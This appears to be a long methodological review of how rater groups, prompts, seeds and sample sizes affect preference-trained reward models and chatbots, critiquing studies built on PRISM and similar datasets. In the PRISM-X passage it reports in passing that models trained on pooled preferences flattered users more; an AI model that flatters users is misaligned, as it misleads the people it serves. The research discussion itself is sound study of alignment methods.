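A reward model that perfectly separated political from practical prompts would learn from either group's data to score hedged answers 0.85 higher on political prompts and 1.39 lower on practical ones. A cruder model that learned a single adjustment for hedging across all prompts would score hedged answers 0.20 higher after training on A's data and 0.62 lower after training on B's. If hedged and unhedged answers were equally likely before tuning, ideal tuning on the cruder model's scores with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce a chatbot that hedges 88% of the time from A's data and one that hedges 0.2% of the time from B's. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and a small dataset makes the cruder result more likely. Testing both chatbots on the same prompts doesn't remove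 the difference, because it arose in training.

When groups do judge differently, a group's data may also contain little information about how it would judge the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated this with a public dataset in which some prompts are requests for help and others are attempts to draw out harmful replies. They used a version with partly synthetic labels, in which every pair of answers had one label for the more helpful answer and one for the more harmless. They then varied how closely the type of prompt matched the rater's aim.

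When raters' priorities matched the prompts perfectly, raters who cared about helpfulness saw only requests for help, and raters who cared about harmlessness saw only attempts to provoke harm. The reward models' accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a helpfulness judgment of a harmful prompt, fell to just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the prompts became more mixed. The perfect match was also the realistic case, because the original dataset's creators had applied only one standard to each kind of prompt.

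The surest control is to have both groups judge the same prompts. If that isn't possible, a researcher can sort the prompts by topic and weight the pairs so that both groups have the same mix of topics. With an even mix, the hedged answer wins 45% of the time in both groups and the false difference disappears. For the overall share, this weighting reduces precision as much as losing 16% of each group's pairs would. Discarding the surplus political prompts from A and the surplus practical ones from B would remove 40% of each group's pairs. Neither weighting nor discarding corrects for differences within a topic. If A's political prompts are mostly about abortion and B's are mostly about taxes, the two groups have still judged different kinds of political prompts.

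### Different answers and different languages

Two groups can write the same prompts and still see different answers, for example because the answers come from different language models. In PRISM, participants' ratings of the opening answers also affect which models' answers they judge later.

Suppose the raters in groups A and B always pick the more accurate answer. That answer is the longer one in 80% of group A's pairs but only half of group B's. Group A's model can then learn to reward length, though nobody in either group cares about it.

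Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of qualities going together in this way. They labelled pairs by a fixed rule that gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions and one quarter to truthfulness. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the reward model ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly on a test set in which they were negatively correlated. When their correlation in training was 0.9, accuracy on that test set fell to 57.8%. On test pairs resembling the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a researcher who tested only on such pairs would barely notice the problem. Showing both groups the same pairs of answers removes this confound, but the researcher must then choose answers varied enough for the groups to disagree about.

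Raters in different countries may also work in different languages. If a base model writes weaker Hindi than English, Hindi speakers choose among worse answers. Training on Hindi preferences may also change the model's behaviour more in Hindi than in English, so a test in English could understate the effect. Translation gives everyone the same items but can change their tone, which matters if the experiment is about politeness. Bilingual raters can judge both versions, although they may differ from most people in their country. Running the whole experiment in English avoids translation, but raters who read English with difficulty may prefer short, simple answers just because they are easier to read.

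### Raters who differ in more than their values

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose two raters rank three answers in the same order, but one gives scores of 90, 60 and 30 and the other gives 62, 58 and 54. If gaps under five points count as ties, the first rater supplies three preference pairs and the second supplies one. A group that stays near the middle of the scale therefore contributes fewer pairs, and only from its clearest preferences. A researcher can rescale each person's scores to have the same spread, but this gives a rater who saw almost no difference between the answers as much influence as one who saw a large difference. Asking raters to choose directly between answers avoids the problem.

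Groups can also differ in how consistently their members choose. If 80% of a group would prefer an answer after careful thought, but raters reverse their choice at random on 20% of pairs, the recorded share falls to 68% and the ideal score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested random errors like these by reversing training labels at five different rates. The share of pairs that a variant of DPO ranked correctly fell from 66.2% to 58.8%.

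Carelessness affects the judgments themselves, so its effect is part of the rater-pool effect. A developer who hired this group would get a model with weaker preferences, but it would be wrong to conclude that the group holds milder views. Stable disagreement within the group could also produce a 68% share. To distinguish carelessness from disagreement, a researcher can ask raters to judge some pairs twice, though this leaves fewer judgments for new pairs.

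Researchers can also mistake the effect of one trait for that of another when the two are correlated. Suppose 60% of young people and 40% of older people prefer a casual answer, whatever their country. If 80% of one country's raters are young and only 40% of another's are, the casual answer gets 56% support in the first country and 48% in the second. Swapping these two pools would change the model, but the cause would be age. To isolate the effect of country, a researcher has to compare people of the same age, education, fluency and any other trait that differs between the pools. With enough traits to match, some groups run out of comparable people.

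### A judge that shares one group's standards

Researchers often measure the trained models' behaviour with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers. If the judge rates direct answers higher and group A also prefers them, A's model will win more comparisons, even if each group is equally happy with its own model.

The judge can also make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. Suppose both models refuse 20% of requests, but group A's model refuses bluntly and group B's model refuses politely. If the judge recognises 95% of blunt refusals and 60% of polite ones, the measured refusal rates would be 19% for A's model and 12% for B's.

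In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tuned language models with small reward models. They evaluated the results first with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, then with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more cases in which further tuning had made the answers worse. An evaluator trained on the same data as the system it tests may therefore make the same errors.

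The best check is to have people from both groups who supplied no training data judge answers from both models. This is expensive, especially when a group is hard to recruit. A cheaper option is to ask the LLM judge narrow questions, such as whether an answer refuses the request, and compare its verdicts with human ones separately for each model. A second LLM judge may not be a very independent check, since nearly all the language models Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way.

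Multiple-choice tests need no judge, but the order of the options can distort their results. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned models on poll answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. When they reversed the order of the options in the test, models that had appeared to move toward one group's answers usually appeared to have moved toward the other's. The models had apparently learned to pick particular option numbers. Shuffling the options in both training and testing should prevent this.

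### How far models differ by chance

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of any new layers. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a researcher can repeat a run with the same data and a different seed.

Liu and colleagues used three seeds for models trained on the party questions. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means a model matches the two parties' typical answers equally often. When they tuned models on example answers and then with DPO, the typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 to 0.023, depending on the base model. The largest for any training method and base model was 0.076. The standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either score. With a standard deviation of 0.023 between seeds, two models trained on identical data would therefore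 differ by more than 0.06 about one time in 20. With 0.076, they would differ by more than 0.21 equally often.

Two reward models can have similar overall accuracy and still prefer different answers. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, one for each combination of five seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) and five for training on preferences. On the two tasks that used preference data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 to 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often. Two group-trained models normally share a base model, so they should differ less by chance than this result suggests. The reward models were also small by current standards, with at most 3 billion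 parameters.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so pairs gave widely different scores to the same answer. The variance averaged above 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. The score gaps between chosen and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant shift. Banerjee and colleagues describe the models as independently trained, but all ten shared one frozen language model and differed only in a small final layer. Some of the spread may therefore be left over from the random starting values of those layers, and ten full training runs might give a different spread.

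The random seed can affect some behaviours much more than others. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, includes two runs of KTO, another preference-tuning method, that differ only in their seed. Their overall scores were 47.8% and 50.3%, but on four-event problems they scored 35.0% and 41.5%. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern across three seeds with the same instruction data, where some cognitive biases were near zero in one run and much stronger in another. Averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned models. Anyone measuring refusals therefore needs to know how much they vary between seeds, and should average several runs.

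New seeds reveal nothing about a second source of chance, which is who happened to take part. Many pairs often come from a small number of people, and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. In *Beyond Demographics*, identifying the rater improved predictions for exactly this reason. The effective sample size is the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information:

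$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $m$ is the number of pairs per rater, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person on the tendency under study, such as favoring long answers. Every pair counts in full if $\rho = 0$, while each rater counts only once if $\rho = 1$, however many pairs they judge.

If 145 raters each judge 40 pairs and $\rho = 0.1$, their 5,800 judgments carry as much information as 5,800 / 4.9, or about 1,180, independent judgments. The table shows other combinations of raters and pairs per rater, also for $\rho = 0.1$. The last column gives the smallest true difference between two groups of that size that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, assuming people are about evenly split on the preference.

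| Raters per group | Pairs per rater | Total pairs | Effective sample size | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 40 | 5,800 | 1,184 | 5.8 points |
| 145 | 400 | 58,000 | 1,418 | 5.3 points |
| 145 | 20 | 2,900 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 73 | 40 | 2,920 | 596 | 8.1 points |
| 580 | 10 | 5,800 | 3,053 | 3.6 points |

Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same people adds little to the effective sample size, whereas spreading 5,800 pairs over four times as many people more than doubles it. The value of $\rho$ depends on the behaviour, so researchers have to estimate it from the data. Pairs can also be related in other ways, for example when six pairs all come from the scores of only four answers.

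These figures describe the judgments. For a trained model, the two sources of chance add up. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation due to the choice of raters, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation due to the seed, and the researcher averages $s$ runs per group, the variance of the difference between two groups is

$$2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, going from one run to ten reduces the standard deviation of the difference only from 0.051 to 0.043. Reducing it much further requires more raters.

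### Equal numbers and statistical power

Making the groups the same size removes unequal data as a confound but reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose group A has 600 raters and group B has 150, each rater judges 40 pairs, and $\rho = 0.1$. If the groups' true preferences differ by 5 percentage points around an even split, a standard test on all the judgments would detect the difference 88% of the time. Cutting A to 150 raters lowers this to 70%. If the researcher then matches the groups on age and country and only 60 raters remain in each, it falls to 35%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the groups have the same preferences.

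How the researcher discards data also matters. Halving the number of pairs per rater, from 40 to 20, reduces the effective sample size by about 15%, while dropping half the raters reduces it by half. If A has more pairs only because its members judged more each, trimming those pairs therefore loses relatively little information. If A has more raters, the researcher can draw several random subsets of 150 raters, train a model on each and average the results. This uses more of A's data while each model still trains on an equal number of pairs, but requires more training runs.

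### Random splits and permutation tests

To run a random-split control, the researcher randomly assigns raters to two groups of the same sizes as the real ones, keeping each rater's pairs together, then trains a model on each group and measures the difference between the models. Repeating this many times shows what differences to expect if group membership has no effect. If $R$ random splits produce $b$ differences at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 splits (38 extra models), and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 splits (198 extra models).

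This is a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled group labels. Running it on the ratings themselves takes much less computation than training models on shuffled groups. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) shuffled demographic profiles among raters and left each person's ratings intact. They counted how often agreement within and between the shuffled groups was as extreme as in the real groups. They applied the test to DICES-350 and to 4,309 people's ratings of offensive comments. Such a test can show whether groups judge differently before any model is trained, but not whether training will enlarge or erase the difference.

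Shuffling individual pairs instead of whole raters would make the shuffled groups too similar, because each group would contain some judgments from nearly every rater and the effects of unusual raters would cancel out. In the example with 145 raters, chance differences would appear less than half as large as they are. Differences between the actual groups would then pass the test too easily.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used random groups to check whether demographics improved their predictions of toxicity ratings. They gave each demographic group its own layer in the model, then repeated the training with raters assigned at random to groups of the same relative sizes. The models trained with real groups never did significantly better than those trained with random ones. For women, the average score was 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. Without this control, they could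 have mistaken a benefit from the extra layers for an effect of demographics.

A random split does not remove the prompt confound. In the hedging example, two random groups of equal size would each write about half their prompts on politics, and the hedged answer would win about 45% of the time in both. The 20-point difference between the demographic groups would then look highly significant. The groups' data do differ, but a careless reader could mistake this for a difference in their judgments.

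When traits such as country and age are correlated, the researcher can shuffle country labels only among people in the same age group. This tests whether country matters when age is held constant, provided each age group includes enough people from both countries. Running several tests also requires a correction, because about one in 20 comparisons with no true difference will pass the 5% threshold by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues report their results both uncorrected and with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

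### The crossed design

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment of prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard. Random assignment makes the prompts independent of who judges them, but raters no longer judge questions they chose to ask. A crossed design keeps those questions by having each group judge its own prompts and the other group's. Both groups see the same candidate answers to each prompt. The researcher can then train four models, one for each combination of prompt group and rater group.

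Let $s_{AB}$ be the result with A's prompts and B's raters, with the other three combinations written the same way. The rater-pool effect, averaged over the two sets of prompts, is

$$\frac{(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BA} - s_{BB})}{2},$$

and the effect of the prompts, averaged over the two groups of raters, is

$$\frac{(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{AB} - s_{BB})}{2}.$$

The two effects add up to $s_{AA} - s_{BB}$, the difference between models trained on each group's judgments of its own prompts. If the result is the share of pairs in which the hedged answer wins, the hedging example has a rater-pool effect of zero and a prompt effect of 20 points. Suppose instead that group B likes hedging less than group A does, preferring it on 60% of political prompts and 10% of practical ones. The simple comparison would then give 30 points, 10 from the raters and 20 from the prompts.

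Having everyone judge both sets of prompts in full doubles the number of judgments and the number of models to train. Some raters may also know or care little about the other group's questions. A layperson judging answers to a doctor's technical question may choose almost at random, which would add inconsistency that neither group shows on its own prompts. Crossing the prompts also doesn't correct for correlated traits or a biased LLM judge. If one group is younger, the design can show that the two pools judge differently, but not whether age is the reason.

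## Experiments in which raters wrote their own prompts

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so splitting the participants by country, age or gender also splits the prompts. How much this matters depends on how much the groups' prompts differ.

### What each group asked about, and which models it preferred

Kirk and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort PRISM's opening prompts by meaning, which placed 70% of them in 22 topics. For each topic, they then used a regression to predict whether a conversation would be about it from the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, controlling for the type of conversation (free choice, values or controversy). Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, when about 1% would be by chance.

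Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants did, and people born in the US asked more about abortion than people born in any other region. But the type of conversation mattered for every topic except climate change, so the instructions shaped the questions at least as visibly as identity did.

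The groups' prompts also overlapped a lot. When Kirk and colleagues looked at small clusters of nearly identical prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants, who still differed in which answers they liked. Fourteen people are too few to show whether religion explains those differences. Because the prompts overlap, a researcher could weight them to give two groups a similar mix of topics, though the 30% of prompts without a topic would be harder to match.

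To compare preferences between groups, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 language models by how often participants rated one above another. They used only the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. Some rankings still varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. Rankings also varied with what people talked about. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

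Balancing the conversation types doesn't balance the topics within each type, so the regional differences could still come partly from the questions raters asked. The differences could also be noise, because random samples of 100 people gave such variable scores that they barely separated the ten leading models. A seven-place shift in one region is hard to interpret without comparing it with the shifts in random groups of the same size.

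### Four models trained on neutral conversations

A student project at Stanford University trained a separate language model on each of four countries' PRISM data. The project has not been peer reviewed, and the online forum where the students posted their write-up automatically rejected it, citing a rule against text that relies on a language model. The students say they have released their code and trained models. The experiment deserves attention because it directly attempts to test whether raters' nationality affects a chatbot, but several of its figures need checking.

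The students used DPO to tune four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on the preferences of raters from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, with one copy for each country. They trained each copy on about 600 preference pairs, made from the highest- and lowest-scored answers to a prompt. They took pairs only from PRISM's unguided conversations, leaving out those about values or controversy. Any national opinions the models acquired from the raters would therefore have come through judgments about everyday matters.

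#### Differences in writing style

The US and UK models answered 30 neutral prompts several times each. The students reported 150 answers from the US model and 140 from the UK model. They measured 22 features of style, such as word count and the number of question marks. For each feature, they sorted the values into 50 bins and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The average was 0.147, which the students called measurable but modest.

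Two samples from the same model would also have a divergence above zero, because their counts never match exactly. For samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers spread over $K$ bins, the expected value is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right),$$

which comes to 0.085 for 50 bins and samples of 150 and 140. That is with natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, which are also common, it is 0.12. The approximation runs low when each bin holds only about three answers per model. An exact calculation for evenly filled bins gives 0.10 and 0.14. Features that fill fewer bins would give less. On these numbers, most of the reported divergence could be noise.

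However, other figures in the write-up suggest a larger sample. The students trained a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart and tested it on five portions of the data in turn, with accuracy ranging from 45.83% to 60.83%. Both percentages are possible with 120 answers per portion, or 600 in all, but not with 58 per portion. If there were 300 answers per model, the divergence expected by chance would be only about 0.04 to 0.06, and the style difference looks real.

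The same doubt affects the three features that the students found to differ reliably. The US model used more colons (by 0.27 standard deviations) and a more varied vocabulary (0.17), and the UK model used more question marks (0.21). With 290 answers, the margin of error is about 0.23, so only the difference in colons would be significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons. With 600 answers, the margin is 0.16 and all three differences would be significant.

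The classifier identified the training country 52.7% of the time. The students describe this as a statistically significant improvement on guessing, but it is less than 1.5 standard errors above 50% with either sample size.

The style difference, if real, may come from the random seed, because the write-up describes only one model per country. Linking the extra colons to American raters would take several runs per country and a random-split control. Even then, the difference could come from the prompts, since Americans and Britons wrote different ones.

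#### Opinions on world affairs

The students then put GlobalOpinionQA's poll questions to all four models and compared the probabilities of their answers with the answers people gave in each country. Similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. To see whether a model had taken on its raters' opinions, they calculated its "own-country advantage" by subtracting its average similarity to the other three countries from its similarity to its training country. The advantage was +0.021 for the UK model, +0.022 for the US model, −0.016 for the Mexico model and −0.033 for the Chile model, and every confidence interval included zero.

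This measure is misleading because all four models matched American and British opinion best, whoever had trained them. Imagine four identical models that score 0.74 for the US and UK, 0.71 for Mexico and 0.70 for Chile, which are all within the reported ranges. The results would be:

| Model's training country | Own-country advantage if all four models were identical | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|
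| US | +0.023 | +0.022 |
| UK | +0.023 | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.030 | −0.033 |

Identical models reproduce the reported pattern almost exactly, so the scores are not evidence that British and American opinions passed to the models, where scores were positive, or that training on Chilean and Mexican preferences failed, where they were negative.

A better test compares two models on the same country's opinions. Let $S_{AB}$ be the similarity between the model trained on country $A$ and the people of country $B$. The average advantage of training on the matching country is

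$$\frac{(S_{AA}-S_{BA})+(S_{BB}-S_{AB})}{2}.$$

If country $A$'s opinions are easy for every model to match, $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BA}$ rise together and the difference doesn't change. If one model is better trained, its scores for both countries rise, and the increases cancel.

The students did compare models on the same country. The UK model matched Chilean opinion better than the Chilean model did, by 0.0024, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value reflects variation between poll questions, so it doesn't show whether another pair of UK and Chilean models would differ in the same direction. The students suspected differences in training quality.

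#### Whether the experiment could have found an effect

Three passes over 600 pairs, with 16 pairs per update, give only about 113 updates. The pairs were also noisy, because the students accepted gaps as small as two points, below Kirk and colleagues' five-point threshold for a tie.

If about 300 Americans each supplied two pairs, and the correlation between one person's judgments were 0.1, the 600 pairs would carry as much information as 545 independent judgments. A comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only differences of about 8.5 percentage points or more.

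The Chilean and Mexican groups must have been much smaller. Outside the US and UK, PRISM has about 900 participants in 33 national studies, an average of 27 each. With two unguided conversations per person and one pair per turn, 27 people would supply only about 185 pairs. The write-up describes the four datasets as balanced at about 600 pairs, but also attributes the weak Chilean and Mexican results to smaller samples. Even if 27 people did supply 600 pairs, those would carry as much information as about 190 independent judgments, and the smallest detectable difference from the US group would be about 12 points.

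These limits apply to the raters' preferences about everyday answers. For the poll test to succeed, a model would also have to turn a taste in travel tips or recipes into opinions on subjects such as democracy and the economy. The null result is therefore weak evidence about rater pools in general. For example, a group could have a large effect on how a chatbot discusses abortion, but this experiment would not detect it because the training data excluded those conversations.

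The model's size may have been a further obstacle. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained reward models on 21,474 PRISM pairs, about 36 times as many as each Stanford model received. Its Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model correctly predicted the choices of raters outside the training data only about 61% of the time. So a model this small can learn something from PRISM, but not much, even with far more data.

Researchers could check what the Stanford setup can detect by tuning two more models on 600 pairs with a known difference, for instance by labelling the shorter answer as preferred for one model and the longer answer for the other. If the tests can't reliably separate those models, they are unlikely to separate models tuned on British and American preferences.

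### Reward models for seven countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained copies of two existing reward models, the small OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3, separately on the preference pairs of PRISM participants from each of seven countries. They kept 15% of each country's participants for testing, so no person's judgments appeared in both the training and test sets. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the models ranked correctly before and after training on all of a country's training pairs.

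| Country | OpenAssistant, before | OpenAssistant, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
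| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

OpenAssistant improved by 3.6 points on average and Tülu 3 by 0.3. A plausible explanation is that OpenAssistant learned things about PRISM that Tülu 3 had already learned, such as how people choose between very short answers, rather than anything specific to a country. The main results can't rule this out, because each model was scored only on participants from its own country. If a model trained on Canadians' choices predicted Mexicans' choices as well as the Mexican model did, the improvement would not be due to nationality.

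The test groups were also small. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 respondents, so a test group of 15% could be only three or four people. The percentages for Mexico with Tülu 3 are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs. The standard error for 122 independent pairs is 4.5 points, and it is larger when a few people supplied all the pairs. OpenAssistant's nine-point improvement in Mexico could therefore depend heavily on the tastes of a few participants.

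Oh and colleagues were mainly interested in a new training method called SCPO. It discards the pairs on which the existing reward model agrees with the country's raters, and gives less weight to those on which the two disagree strongly. The idea is that mild disagreements reflect culture, while extreme ones may be errors or unusual views. With tuned settings, SCPO raised OpenAssistant's average accuracy to 63.4%, versus 62.1% for ordinary training.

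Discarding pairs without adjusting the weights produced models that got only 46.9% of all test pairs right, which is worse than guessing, but 63.0% of the pairs the original model had got wrong. These figures imply an accuracy of about 35% on the pairs the original had got right, so the models had mostly learned to contradict it. Disagreement with a general reward model is therefore a poor definition of national taste, because it includes that model's mistakes and the raters' inconsistency. Oh and colleagues caution against treating these pairs as authentic cultural values.

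To control for the amount of data, they also trained on a random selection of pairs for each country, with the same number of pairs and the same weighting as the filtered selection. Average accuracy was 60.3% with random selection and 63.7% with the filter, so the choice of pairs clearly mattered. But the control doesn't test whether the useful pairs were specific to the country. Filtering another country's pairs in the same way would test that.

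On GlobalOpinionQA, the SCPO models matched their countries' poll answers much better than the original OpenAssistant did in Chile (92.6 against 83.0 out of 100), Mexico and Canada, but slightly worse in Australia. These changes are larger than any in the Stanford project. However, Oh and colleagues tested only countries where SCPO had worked best on PRISM. Training may also have changed how spread out the reward scores were. If the scores are now closer together, they can match divided public opinion better without favoring the right answers. Scoring the Chilean model on Canadian opinions, and the Canadian model on Chilean ones, would help to show whether the gains came from learning each country's opinions or from this change in spread.

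### Explaining regional preferences in words

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why some PRISM groups favor certain models. Their method turns preference pairs into a short list of written principles, called a "constitution". A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, and an algorithm groups similar ones. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the constitution keeps those that best reproduce the raters' choices. Another copy of the model can use the constitution to judge answers, much as a reward model would.

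One group came from a region that ranked Mistral 7B unusually high, and the other from a region that ranked Llama 7B unusually low. Findeis and colleagues don't name the regions, but the descriptions match Africa and Asia in the rankings by Kirk and colleagues. They took 30 pairs from the first region in which participants preferred Mistral's answer, and 80 pairs from the second in which participants rejected Llama's. GPT-4o reproduced each group's preferences better with that group's constitution than without one, but the constitutions did not transfer well between groups. The Mistral group's principles favored concise answers, while the Llama group's often favored more detailed ones.

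The selection of pairs could produce this result even if people in the two regions had identical tastes. Mistral's answer won in all 30 pairs. If Mistral tends to write shorter answers than other models, "choose the more concise answer" will explain most of those pairs regardless of who judged them. Similarly, the 80 pairs may show only how Llama's answers differ from the ones that beat them. A researcher could check this by applying the method to pairs in which people from other regions preferred Mistral. If conciseness comes up again, it is a feature of Mistral's winning answers rather than of the region's tastes.

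Findeis and colleagues also held out no data, because they had too few pairs. They considered this acceptable for explaining a dataset, but the constitutions may not predict the same people's next choices. Across 7,490 PRISM pairs from all participants, a principle favoring overly long answers agreed with 58% of the choices to which it applied, so a region that really preferred brevity would differ from the overall pool. However, length alone is unlikely to explain much, because a regression by Kirk and colleagues found that length, formatting, refusals and similar features together accounted for only 6% of the variance in scores.

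### What information about the rater adds

A group-trained model is useful only if it predicts its group's choices better than a pooled model does. Raj provides a pooled benchmark. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained on 1,113 participants correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. This accuracy is close to the averages for the seven national models, though the test data differ.

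Raj then adjusted the model's scores to each person's use of the rating scale. If $r$ is the pooled model's score for an answer, the predicted rating from person $j$ is

$$a_j r + b_j,$$

where $b_j$ shows how generous the person is and $a_j$ how strongly their ratings respond to the model's score. Since most people supplied few ratings, Raj pulled each estimate toward the average, with a stronger pull where the data were thinner. This reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Correcting for generosity alone achieved most of the gain. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 68.3% in that test, because neither $b_j$ nor a positive $a_j$ changes which of two answers scores higher.

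Demographics explained little of the variation in how people used the scale. Of six traits Raj tested, only gender was significantly related to generosity, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. One of the six was political orientation, which PRISM's survey doesn't ask about, so it is unclear what that variable measured. The test also covered generosity and responsiveness, and two groups with the same averages on both could still prefer different answers.

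Data is scarce when reward models are trained for individuals instead of groups. *Drift* (2025) notes that each PRISM participant contributed at most 50 judgments, too few for a reliable personal reward model. *EXACT* (2026) trained such models as a comparison method, and their accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the underlying language model. The pooled model's advantage may come from having more data, and a model for a group of several hundred people could fall between the personal and pooled models.

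In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training on everyone's data and learning a small adjustment for each person. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and compared four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. Two had no PRISM training, but one of these received a description of the participant in its prompt. The third was trained on the pooled data with DPO, and the fourth combined pooled training with the personal adjustments.

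Participants most often preferred the first response of the personally adjusted model (31.8% of trials), followed by the pooled model (28.5%), the untrained model (22.0%) and the model with a description (17.7%). The gap between the top two was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the benefit thus came from shared preferences. Some of these have doubtful value, since both PRISM-trained models flattered users more.

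Self-written prompts may help explain why the pooled model did so well. *PRISM-X* points out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn which answers suit which questions. If older people ask more about elections and prefer a certain style of answer, the model can use that style for election questions without knowing anyone's age. A model trained only on older people's preferences would then have less advantage over the pooled model on the questions they usually ask, though it might still respond differently to questions that every group asks.

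Telling the model about a person's demographics didn't help. Versions given the participant's age, gender, employment status and similar details averaged 52 out of 100, compared with 59 for versions that also had a summary of the person's preferences and 65 for the personally adjusted model. The versions with descriptions wrote shorter answers, and they no longer ranked significantly lower once the team controlled for length. The result is therefore better evidence about prompting than about whether demographic groups like different answers.

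In a separate test, GPT-4o tried to predict each participant's ranking of the four conversations from a profile that included demographics and a statement of values. It picked the right favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The conversation that participants themselves rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. GPT-4o could have beaten chance just by choosing what most people like, so the profile may have contributed little.

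Some research that uses PRISM relies on simulated ratings instead of the original ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, takes prompts and profiles from PRISM but uses GPT-4o to simulate the participants' preferences. The roughly 110,000 preferences this produced are not evidence about real raters.

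## Experiments in which all groups judged answers from the same set

When every group judges the same set of answers, a difference between two groups' models can't come from the groups having asked about different subjects. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI-26, used this design to compare raters by gender, politics and ethnicity.

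The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person rated five prompt-answer pairs drawn at random from a common set of 1,761, and German participants read translations. The prompts came from public collections of harmful or bias-testing questions, filtered for words related to gender. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told the model to reply as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

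Participants rated how far they agreed, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and stereotypically biased. They gave 5,475 ratings of each quality, about three per item. Emotional awareness meant the ability to identify and consider the user's emotions correctly.

One user asked why women are such a pain, and the model replied that they are a blessing to humanity, caring and nurturing. A rater could reasonably call this reply both kind and stereotyped. Participants rated some answers as emotionally aware, and they also rated 33.5% of these as stereotypically biased and 20.8% as toxic.

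### Differences in the ratings

Ali and colleagues merged the five options into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", then fitted a regression for ordered categories:

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ij} > k)}{P(y_{ij} \le k)} = \beta^{\top} z_i + u_i + v_{c(j)} - \theta_k.$$

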